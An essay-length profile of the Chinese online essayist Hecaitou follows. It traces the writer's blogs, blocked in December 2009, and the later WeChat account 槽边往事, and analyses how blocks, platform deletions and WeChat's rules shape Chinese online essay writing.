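# Hecaitou (和菜头): a career in Chinese online essays, from independent blog to the WeChat account 槽边往事

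## Who Hecaitou is, and where Chinese online essayists publish

Hecaitou (和菜头) is the pen name of a Chinese essayist who became known in the 2000s through independent blogs and later moved to a channel inside the messaging app WeChat. English sources sometimes spell the name He Caitou. The blog and the WeChat channel share a title, 槽边往事, literally "past events beside the trough". The two early web addresses were caobian.info, which matches the title's first two characters in romanised form, and hecaitou.net, which matches the pen name. Both became unreachable from mainland China in December 2009.

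In *China* (2009), the citizen-media site Global Voices already called Hecaitou a "veteran Internet essayist", and identified the writer only by the essays. It mentioned the block together with those of Lian Yue, whom it introduced as a renowned columnist, and Hu Yong, who taught new media at Peking University.

The blog ChinaGeeks translated part of a Hecaitou post on how to read the news, and China Digital Times shared the translation, under the title *ChinaGeeks*, with its readers, who follow Chinese media and censorship. Hecaitou advises reading the opposite of what the domestic media report, which yields some of the truth. The foreign press probably has more of it, Hecaitou says, but its conclusions may be wrong because many reporters write to fit their own opinions. Readers therefore have to work things out for themselves, since "the truth is always a jigsaw puzzle". Hecaitou promises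 only "some" of the truth from reading the opposite, which wouldn't work as a literal rule because a false report has many opposites and at most one of them happened. This one translated passage is a small sample of a productive writer's work.

The details of Hecaitou's working life outside the essays, including employers, job titles and dates, remain unconfirmed, as does any forum writing before the blogs. On the first morning of 2024, 和菜头 (2024) reported in *2023年文章一览* ("2023's articles at a glance") that 槽边往事 had published 409 pieces in 2023, 32 of them in December. That average of more than one a day suggests a full-time occupation, but the count alone can't establish this because a piece may be a long essay or a few lines. The New Year note itself is little more than a list, a greeting and a picture.

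### The places to publish

Chinese online essayists have had five main places to publish.

The oldest venue is the forum, where anyone with an account can start a thread and others can reply. Tianya (天涯) was among the largest. Then came the portal-hosted blog, a personal page on a big commercial site such as Sina or Sohu, which supplied the software, the storage and often the audience. An independent blog sits on the writer's own domain. The writer rents the name and server space and handles everything else. A microblog sends short posts to an account's followers. Sina Weibo, the best-known Chinese service, opened in August 2009. A WeChat public account sends full-length articles to subscribers inside WeChat, the Tencent-owned app where they also talk to their friends.

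| Form | Who controls the address | How readers receive a new post | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | The company that runs the forum | They visit the board, where fresh replies usually lift a thread to the top | Moderators and the company; sometimes the author |
| Portal-hosted blog | The portal | They visit the page or find it through the portal's own listings | The author and the portal |
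| Independent blog | The writer, as long as the domain registration lasts | They visit the address or use a feed reader, a program that checks blogs for new posts | The writer and the company that rents out the server |
| Microblog | The platform company | It appears in their timeline, directly or through someone's repost | The author and the platform |
| WeChat public account | Tencent | It arrives in the app, or a friend forwards it | The author and Tencent |

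Except on an independent blog, a single company owns the essayist's address, brings in the readers and can delete the text. Independent bloggers avoid that company's control but also lose its readers, since people don't come across a private domain while chatting with family.

Writers who depend on a host risk losing their blogs for reasons that have little to do with any particular essay. In 2010, CBS News reported in *Dozens of Outspoken Blogs Shut Down in China* that Yao Yuan, the owner of an internet-promotion company in Shanghai, had listed at least 61 closed blogs on Sohu, including his own. He could publish the list only because he kept a separate blog that still worked.

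Moving from the portals to a friendlier host still carried risk. Luo Yonghao founded the blog site Bullog.cn in 2006, and it drew a following in Chinese cultural circles. AsiaNews reported in *China, new crackdown on the web. Blog site closed* (2009) that the authorities blocked the entire site in January 2009 over "dangerous" information on political and current affairs. Every writer on Bullog.cn lost their blog address at once, including those who had never written about politics.

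The government treated microblogs more harshly. In *Microblogs Have Become the Focus of Internet Censorship in China*, the journalist and blogger Bei Feng (2012) describes what happened to Fanfou, an early Chinese service modelled on Twitter. After the riot in Xinjiang in July 2009, officials asked Fanfou to take down posts about it and discovered that the site had almost no control over its content. Within days the government had told Fanfou and a similar service to shut down. Sina Weibo opened the following month with a monitoring department already in place. Being able to delete posts was therefore close to a condition of staying in business, and any large Chinese platform an essayist joined after 2009 had met it.

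Bei Feng also passes on a list of requirements for microblog operators, which a Twitter user had published from an internal notice on real-name registration. According to the list, operators had to screen every message from accounts with more than 100,000 followers before it went out, and delete designated material within five minutes. A leaked list is weaker evidence than a published rule, but if it is accurate, writers who gained a large following came under closer inspection.

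### Network block and platform deletion

Chinese readers can lose access to an essay in two ways. A network block cuts them off from the whole site, while platform deletion removes the essay or the author's account from the host's servers.

Suppose a writer finishes a three-thousand-character essay about a flooded railway underpass, asking why nobody closed the road. The writer first posts it on an independent blog hosted outside mainland China. Feed readers pick it up within the hour, and a few thousand people open it. Then the site stops loading in Shanghai. The Great Firewall, which blocks selected foreign-hosted sites from the mainland, can do this in several ways. It can return a false numeric address when a reader's computer looks up the domain name, or it can drop traffic on its way to the real address. Both methods depend on the traffic passing through a point that the state controls.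 *Officials Increase Censorship of Foreign and Domestic Web Sites*, from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US government body, explains that officials control the gateway connection between the mainland and the global internet.

The essay stays online, and the writer can still edit it. Readers in Hong Kong can open it, as can readers in Shanghai who use software to bypass the filter. But a filter that works by domain name or IP address blocks the whole site, so other mainland readers lose access to ten years of essays, not just the one about the underpass. The writer can copy everything to a new domain in an afternoon, but finding the readers again takes far longer, and the new domain can be blocked too.

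Nobody sends notice of a block either, so outsiders usually have to infer one from its pattern. The New York Times did this in December 2008, when users in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou could not open its site for more than three days. Readers in Hong Kong, Japan and the United States had no trouble, and the paper found no technical fault. The CECC, which recounts the case, adds that official involvement in any particular block is difficult to confirm.

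The second copy of the essay goes out through a WeChat public account. Subscribers receive it in the app and forward it to group chats, and by midnight it has far more readers than the blog ever had. Then Tencent removes it. The link now opens a short notice in both Toronto and Chengdu. Using a VPN to get past the Great Firewall doesn't help, because Tencent has removed the only copy at that address. Last spring's noodle essay is still online, and the account still has its subscribers, who will receive whatever the writer publishes tomorrow.

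Deletion is therefore the more complete loss for a single essay, while the block does more damage to a body of work. This holds only while the account survives. If the company closes the account, the writer loses both the archive and the subscriber list and has no server from which to rebuild them. A careful essayist will still have drafts at home, but has no way to keep the subscribers.

Real deletions closely resemble the imagined one, except that copies tend to get out. The novelist Murong Xuecun shared an essay on Sina Weibo on 25 July 2012, and it was gone within a day, according to *stirring essay by Murong Xuecun*, a message the translator Clark (2012) sent to an academic mailing list. By 30 July an English translation was circulating, along with an image of the Chinese original, which is harder for a keyword filter to scan than text. Koetse recounts in *No Man's City* that Zhang Wumao's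 essay on the 20 million people who "pretend" to live in Beijing also spread widely on Chinese social media before it was censored, and that state media accused it of harming relations between locals and migrants. Both essays had found readers before they were deleted, which limits what deletion can achieve.

Bei Feng cites a magazine report that Sina could also place a post in "temporary segregation", where only its author can see it. The author may then think that readers weren't interested.

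A court notice quoted by Bei Feng ruled out a suit by the writer of the underpass essay against either the company or the officials behind it. The Supreme People's Court issued the notice on 13 July 2009, telling courts not to accept cases "involving Internet management". These included civil complaints over articles that a website had deleted at a government department's request, over closed blogs, and over removals made without the author's consent or knowledge. They also included challenges to the departments themselves.

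When a platform deletes a post, the decision is only partly its own. In April 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, opened a two-month campaign against "self-media" (自媒体), social media accounts run by members of the public. China Media Project reports in *Shades of Yellow* (2024) that the campaign named five categories of content and called on platforms to strengthen their controls across the board. The first category was staged fakery, after an influencer had made a video with an invented story about a schoolchild's lost homework book. Essayists have little to do with such stunts, but the platforms do the enforcing, and a company ordered to tighten all its controls has good reason to err on the side of removal.

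### Three tests of standing

Standing means a writer's position among peers and readers. The evidence for it is recognition by peers, the size of the readership, and how long the writer has kept writing. Blocks and deletions distort all three.

Hecaitou has some peer recognition, meaning recognition from people who know the field, such as other essayists, editors and translators. Global Voices used the word "veteran", and ChinaGeeks translated a post. But both wrote in English for readers with a strong interest in Chinese media and censorship, and an essayist who writes about distrust of the news suits those readers far better than one who writes about food or films. This recognition is good evidence that informed outsiders took Hecaitou seriously around 2009, but weaker evidence of what other Chinese essayists thought. Being blocked also attracts attention, which can make a writer look more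 central than the essays alone would.

Readership figures mean little without their platform and date, although they seem more objective because platforms publish them. According to Bei Feng, Sina Weibo had about five million users at the end of 2009 and reported 368 million in August 2012. A following of 100,000 would have equalled 2% of all users at the earlier date and less than 0.03% at the later one. Account closures also make follower counts unreliable. Xiao Han, a law professor, re-registered on Sina nearly 200 times after the company cancelled his accounts, Bei Feng writes. People in his position could regain several hundred followers in a couple of days, perhaps a thousand, so his latest account would have had the following of a beginner. No platform publishes figures for independent blogs, and someone who reads through a tunnel may appear in the server's log as a visitor from another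 country. A very large readership for a single essay, such as Zhang Wumao's, also doesn't show whether anyone came back for the next one.

Length of activity is the hardest of the three to fake, and Hecaitou has a strong record. Global Voices described the blogs as longstanding in December 2009, and the writer's own tally runs to the end of 2023, which makes at least fourteen years under one pen name. Few online careers last that long when a host or a filter can end one overnight. But a diarist with almost no readers beyond a dozen loyal friends could last as long. The measure also misses brilliant essayists whose accounts kept vanishing. Long survival on Chinese platforms may reflect caution about what to publish, and we can't tell from the number of years whether the reason was caution, stamina or luck.

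## The independent blogs and the block of December 2009

The start dates of hecaitou.net and caobian.info are unknown, as is how often Hecaitou updated them. Judging by its name, caobian.info was probably the blog titled 槽边往事. The earliest dated trace of either blog is from April 2008, when Hecaitou was quarrelling with nationalists.

On 8 April 2008 Oiwan Lam, who wrote many of the China items at Global Voices, pointed English readers to a Hecaitou post about the "angry youth" at the website China.com. Angry youth (愤青) is a common Chinese label for young people who argue furiously online, usually in the nationalist cause. Those at China.com were attacking an opinion piece in the newspaper Nanfang Daily that called for a free press on the Tibet issue. According to Lam, they used the language of the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval of 1966 to 1976, when people often denounced others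 instead of answering them.

The opinion piece was probably "How To Find The Truth About Lhasa", an essay by the journalist Chang Ping dated 3 April. A week after the first notice, Lam mentioned on Global Voices that this essay had started a dispute in the Chinese media. The subject and dates fit, but the notice about Hecaitou doesn't give the piece's title or author.

Hecaitou responded to the angry youth by calling them "nationalist traitors". According to Global Voices' summary of the post, the term means people who use nationalism for personal gain. Nationalists normally use "traitor" as an insult for anyone who seems to side with foreigners. Hecaitou used it against nationalists themselves. If a traitor is someone who sells out the country for private gain, the word may also apply to someone who waves the flag to become famous on a forum.

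It's good rhetoric, but the charge concerns the users' motives, which don't determine whether their claims were true. A user who shouted about Tibet only for the attention could still have been right about a particular fact. It is also awkward for Hecaitou to object to the language of denunciation and then reply with a denunciation. In his defence, posts made up mostly of abuse contain little argument to answer.

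### The essay on the media

The quarrel at China.com was about who may report on Tibet. The post that the blog ChinaGeeks later translated is about a related problem, what readers should do with the reports they get. China Digital Times shared the translation on an undated page, but the site numbers its posts in rising order, and this one has a lower number than *"Terminal Man" Returns to China*, an item of 19 February 2010. The translation was therefore probably out by then, but Hecaitou could have written the original before or after the December blocks.

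Hecaitou introduces the advice to read domestic reports in reverse as something "we've learned" over many years, so it is a rule of thumb from experience. For yes-or-no questions, it helps only if the newspaper is wrong more than half the time. Suppose a paper gives the wrong answer to four out of five questions that embarrass officials, such as whether a factory leaked. A reader who flips every answer will be right four times in five, and a reader who believes the paper will be right once. If the paper is wrong only one time in five, the reader who flips its answers will be right less often than the reader who believes them.

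The rule works even less well for news that isn't a yes or a no, which is most news. Suppose the paper reports that nine people died in a flooded mine, and the reader knows this is false. Nine has no opposite, so the true number could be eight, ten or ninety. The reader will probably guess higher, and will probably be right to, since officials seldom exaggerate deaths in their own district. But that guess comes from knowing how officials behave, which the reader knew before opening the paper.

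A report can also be true and still mislead. In August 2020 China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, reported street demonstrations in Belarus in support of the country's leader, Alexander Lukashenko. A commentator writing from China conceded in Hong Kong Free Press (*Reading between the crowds*, 2020) that the report had some truth in it, because such demonstrations had taken place. But they were sparse, and massive crowds had filled the main square in Minsk to oppose him. A reader who assumed the opposite of CCTV's report could conclude that nobody demonstrated for Lukashenko, which is false, or that people demonstrated against him, which is true. To choose between these, the reader needs an outside source, such as a photograph of the square.

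A more modest version of the first step is still useful. Even when officials had reason to shape a report, readers can use it to identify which subject was sensitive and where to look for an omission.

The foreign press comes second in the essay, for times when the domestic papers hold "nothing readable". Hecaitou attributes its mistakes to reporters who write in line with their own opinions, but opinion can't have been the only cause. In March 2009 the authorities barred foreign journalists from the Tibetan Autonomous Region and expelled them from Tibetan areas of western China, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists, in *Attacks on the Press 2009* (2010). They wanted to prevent reporting on the anniversary of the 2008 riots. Two months later, a year after the Sichuan earthquake, police harassed reporters there. A correspondent with no opinions, stuck in Beijing, would still have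 got parts of the Tibet story wrong, and readers who correct only for a reporter's politics will miss such errors.

Many Chinese readers could not easily take the second step. The Independent's *China's 'bridge blogs' show Great Firewall's other side*, an article about sites that translate writing between Chinese and English, notes that translators covered only a fraction of online material in either direction. A reader without English depended on someone with their own opinions to pick and translate articles.

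The essay compares truth to a jigsaw that readers must put together themselves. Unlike someone doing a boxed jigsaw, a person following the news in 2009 had no picture to work from, was missing pieces, and had several that belonged to a different puzzle. The comparison works best where sources with opposed interests agree. If a state newspaper and a hostile foreign one both place a riot on the same street on the same afternoon, the reader can accept the place and time with some confidence, even while the number of dead remains in dispute. Checking sources this way takes a lot of time, and Hecaitou's translated passage doesn't offer a quicker method for readers who have little of it.

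### A year of closures

Independent Chinese blogs were one source of extra pieces, and 2009 was a bad year for them. Several political anniversaries fell that year, including the twentieth anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown, and controls that had seemed temporary around the 2008 Olympics stayed in place.

On 5 January seven government bodies opened a campaign against "vulgar" content online. They published lists of offending sites, including one called Kuaiche, which was listed for low and vulgar pictures in its image channel. Four days later Bullog (牛博网), the blog site that Luo Yonghao had founded, stopped loading. Global Voices' *China's anti-smut campaign and political censorship* (2009), citing Bei Feng, attributes this to the site's commentary rather than to vulgarity. On 11 January Luo wrote that the internet provider net.cn had emailed him to say that Bullog carried a huge amount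 of harmful commentary on current affairs and had to "rectify and reform".

AsiaNews had described the closing as a block by the authorities. Luo's account makes it look more like platform deletion, with a Chinese company taking down a whole site at once. The difference mattered to anyone deciding where to publish next. Bullog continued as bullogger.com on an overseas server, which a Chinese provider could not shut down but the Great Firewall could block. Hecaitou's two blogs were presumably on foreign servers too, given how they were later cut off.

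Observers disagreed about the purpose of the January campaign. The internet researcher Rebecca MacKinnon, whom Global Voices cites, pointed out that tools built to censor pornography in China had ended up affecting political writing more. The email to Luo supports her point, as does a 2005 report by the OpenNet Initiative, a university research project that tested filtering in China. It found that only about 10% of pornographic sites were unreachable from the mainland, while sites about Tibetan independence or the 1989 crackdown were almost impossible to open.

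Wang (2010), in *互聯網的內容審查與網絡亞文化* ("Internet content censorship and online subculture"), cites the same finding but thinks that Western observers overemphasized the political side. Wang writes that they began to see the campaign as a disguised political purge when Bullog closed, though closing an opinion site like it had little bearing on most Chinese users' lives online. The campaign disrupted those users' routines when it reached animation, comics and games sites. Nine rounds of published lists included most of the services that ordinary users visited every day, and this drew politically indifferent people into mocking the censors.

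MacKinnon and Wang can both be right, since the censors could shut Bullog for its politics in the same month that they annoyed millions of gamers for other reasons. But Wang's point about scale is hard to dispute. China had 384 million internet users at the end of 2009, so a blog with a million regular readers, an enormous number for an independent site, would have reached about one in 384.

The year's other controls affected much larger services. Lam (2009) noted in *Latest posts by Oiwan Lam from March, 2009* that a blogger called Aw Guo found YouTube unreachable in March and checked with friends on Twitter before announcing that China had blocked it. The microblog service Fanfou was shut down in July.

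### The last week of December

On Friday 25 December 2009, both of Hecaitou's blogs became unreachable from mainland China. Lian Yue's site, lianyue.net, followed on Tuesday the 29th. Late on the evening of Wednesday the 30th, Hu Yong found that mainland readers could no longer open his blog at yong.hu. Global Voices covered the three cases together under a headline that used "GFWed", from the initials of the Great Firewall, as a verb.

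Hu Yong noticed the problem on the 30th, but the block could have begun hours or days earlier, so the order of events is a little less certain than it looks from the dates.

Hecaitou's two domains failed on the same day. Someone may have listed everything the writer published, but the firewall can also block a numeric server address, so if both blogs were on one server, a single entry aimed at either would have blocked both. An accident is unlikely because four domains belonging to three well-known writers became unreachable, or were first noticed to be unreachable, within six days. It was also not the first time for Lian Yue, since Global Voices described lianyue.net as "yet another" of his blogs to go.

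The reason for the blocks is unknown. Luo received an email containing an accusation against Bullog, but Hecaitou received no accusation and could not tell which post, if any, had led to the block. The three writers' subjects don't establish the reason either. Hu Yong, for example, was not calling for street protests. Wang quotes Hu's view that the internet in China satisfied both people's desire to take part in politics and their desire to keep away from it.

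Hecaitou's immediate response is not on record either. Hecaitou did have another outlet of some kind, because Global Voices printed the handle @hecaitou beside the name, as it did for the other two. A second domain had given little protection against a block that hit both domains on the same day. Hecaitou could use the handle to announce a new address, but only to people who already followed it.

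### Recognition, and what a block says about influence

By the time of the blocks, people who followed Chinese blogs for work or as a hobby had been picking out Hecaitou's posts for more than a year and a half. ESWN, a Hong Kong site that translated Chinese news and blog posts, published an English version of the "nationalist traitor" post in 2008. ChinaGeeks, which The Independent counts among the bridge blogs, translated the essay on the media. The translators chose these posts independently, from far more Chinese writing than they had time to translate. The notices at Global Voices and China Digital Times are weaker evidence of interest in his work, since in both cases an editor was passing on someone else's translation.

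Global Voices' own description of Hecaitou, "veteran Internet essayist", is more significant because it recognizes the essays themselves. Lian Yue could be identified by a column and Hu Yong by a university post, but Hecaitou was identified by a long record of writing online. The recognition still came from outside. About a third of the readers of chinaSMACK, another bridge blog, were in the United States and 18% were in China, according to its founder's figures in The Independent. If ChinaGeeks had a similar audience, most of the people who came across Hecaitou there could never have been regular readers of the Chinese blog.

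The block is a poor measure of how many people read Hecaitou. It is slight evidence that he was well known, since somebody, or some automatic rule, put the addresses on a list, and the other names from that week were prominent. But the novelist Han Han's blog on the portal Sina drew more than 400 million visits in its first four years, and it stayed up. Part of the explanation may be that closing it would have angered a vast number of people. A simpler part is that Sina could delete any single post of his, so the authorities had no need to block the address. They had no such control over a blog on a foreign server, however many readers it had.

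The block also reduced whatever influence Hecaitou had, though it might seem to be evidence of that influence. Wang describes the people who knew how to get around the firewall as a fairly elite minority, and most users as indifferent to politics and unfamiliar with the tools. After 25 December, only that minority of mainland readers could still open hecaitou.net or caobian.info. An essayist who wanted to reach the rest again had to publish on a platform they already used, which a Chinese company controlled.

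## The WeChat account 槽边往事 and the essay collections

Hecaitou kept the title 槽边往事 for the WeChat account, so readers who remembered the blog could recognise it. The date of the first post is unconfirmed, but it can't have come soon after the block, because WeChat launched in January 2011 and only added public accounts in August 2012, more than two and a half years after the two blogs became unreachable. Hecaitou's reasons for the move are also unconfirmed. The block would have been a good reason, but readers were also on WeChat by then, and many writers whose blogs weren't blocked moved there too.

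Hecaitou had a reputation before WeChat launched. All the confirmed recognition, including that from Global Voices, dates from the blog years. It may explain why some readers followed Hecaitou to WeChat, but it is not evidence of what other essayists thought of the work published there.

### Roughly a piece a day

Hecaitou's own count of 409 pieces in 2023 is the best evidence of how often the account published. The count is consistent with a daily schedule but does not prove one, because Hecaitou must have published more than once on some days. At two pieces a day, the year's output could have appeared on 205 days, with nothing published on the other 160.

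Hecaitou published 32 pieces in December 2023, close to the average of just over 34 for the other eleven months. This makes long silences that year less likely, since a writer who worked in bursts would probably have had a December further from the average, though one month is weak evidence. "Nearly every day" is a fair description of 2023. Whether Hecaitou kept up that pace in 2025 and 2026, or published at all, is unconfirmed.

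WeChat's rules favor this regularity. The type of account open to individuals can normally send its subscribers one message a day, which may contain several articles. Unused days don't carry over, so a writer who skips a day loses that chance to appear in the app. A blogger had less to lose by waiting, since a feed reader would pick up a new post whenever it came.

### Links, comments and reader numbers

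An ordinary WeChat article allows only one link to the outside web, at the foot of the page, whereas a blog post can link to anything. This is awkward for Hecaitou, who had told readers to assemble the truth from several sources. If he compares three foreign reports, he can't link to all of them, so he has to quote or summarise them, and readers have to trust his summary or look for the originals.

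Comments also work differently on WeChat, where the writer chooses which ones appear. This keeps out the kind of abuse Hecaitou received from the angry youth in 2008, but it makes the visible comments a poor sample of what readers thought, because the writer may not have published the complaints.

WeChat shows the public how many views an article has had, but only the account's owner can see the number of subscribers. The public view counter also stops at "100,000+", so an essay with 110,000 views looks the same as one with three million. Even below that limit, views don't reliably indicate how many subscribers an account has, because readers forward essays to people who don't subscribe. If 10,000 subscribers open an essay and forward it, it could reach 90,000 views without the account gaining a single subscriber. Hecaitou's view and subscriber figures are both unconfirmed.

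### Losing a post and losing an account

WeChat writers already risked losing their whole accounts by the spring of 2014. China Digital Times translated the names of some of the accounts that disappeared on 13 March that year, and connected the deletions with a wider crackdown on social media. Some names were openly political, such as "Truth Channel" and "Political and Economic Observer", but others, such as "History and Culture Talk" and "Recommended Reading", could have belonged to a literary essayist. A mild name doesn't prove that the contents were mild, but the list gave writers no reason to think a bookish title would protect them.

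There is better evidence for single posts. In *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity*, a study for the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, Ng (2015) made what he called the first attempt to systematically identify what WeChat censored on public accounts. He collected more than 36,000 posts between June 2014 and March 2015 and checked over time whether each was still there. He found that sensitive keywords were more common in the posts WeChat had removed. The study would have missed any post removed before he first downloaded it, so it probably undercounts the fastest deletions.

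The keyword finding is of limited use to a working essayist. Suppose WeChat deletes 20 of 1,000 posts, and a sensitive word appears in half of the deleted posts and a tenth of the rest. The word is five times as common among the deleted posts, but only 10 of the 108 posts that contain it were deleted. A writer who avoided the word would give up about ten essays that would have survived for every one that would have been deleted, and the word would not explain the other 10 deletions. At Hecaitou's 2023 pace, a writer has to guess more than once a day whether a post will be deleted.

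### Paid columns and books

Writers on WeChat can earn money from readers' tips and advertising, and some Chinese writers also sell column subscriptions on separate apps. Hecaitou's income from these sources is unconfirmed, as is the existence of a paid column.

*The price of knowledge* (Xing, 2017), an article in the newspaper China Daily, gives figures for two other columnists. Luo Yonghao, who had founded Bullog and by then ran a smartphone company, had more than 30,000 subscribers paying 199 yuan a year for articles on running a startup. His subscriptions had started that month and already came to about six million yuan, before the app took any share. Zhang Xiaoyu, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, charged the same price for short histories of big international companies. He had more than 8,000 paying readers within a month, or about 1.6 million yuan.

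These sums are a poor guide to what a general essayist could earn. Luo was already famous, and both men were selling knowledge that buyers might hope to use at work, which an essay on food or distrust of the news doesn't offer. At Hecaitou's 2023 output, 199 yuan a year would come to only about half a yuan per piece. The business depends on thousands of subscribers renewing each year, and first-month figures can't show whether they will.

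Paying in advance changes what the writer owes. Readers tip for an essay they have just finished, so a writer who takes a month off loses only that month's tips. Subscribers to a yearly column have paid for essays that haven't been written yet, so a writer who takes a month off breaks a promise to them.

The titles, publishers and dates of Hecaitou's essay collections are unconfirmed, as are any reviews. Beyond sales, a printed collection is useful to an essayist who publishes on WeChat because Tencent can't remove copies that readers own. But print doesn't avoid censorship, since a mainland publisher reviews a manuscript before printing it, while people may read an online essay before it is deleted.
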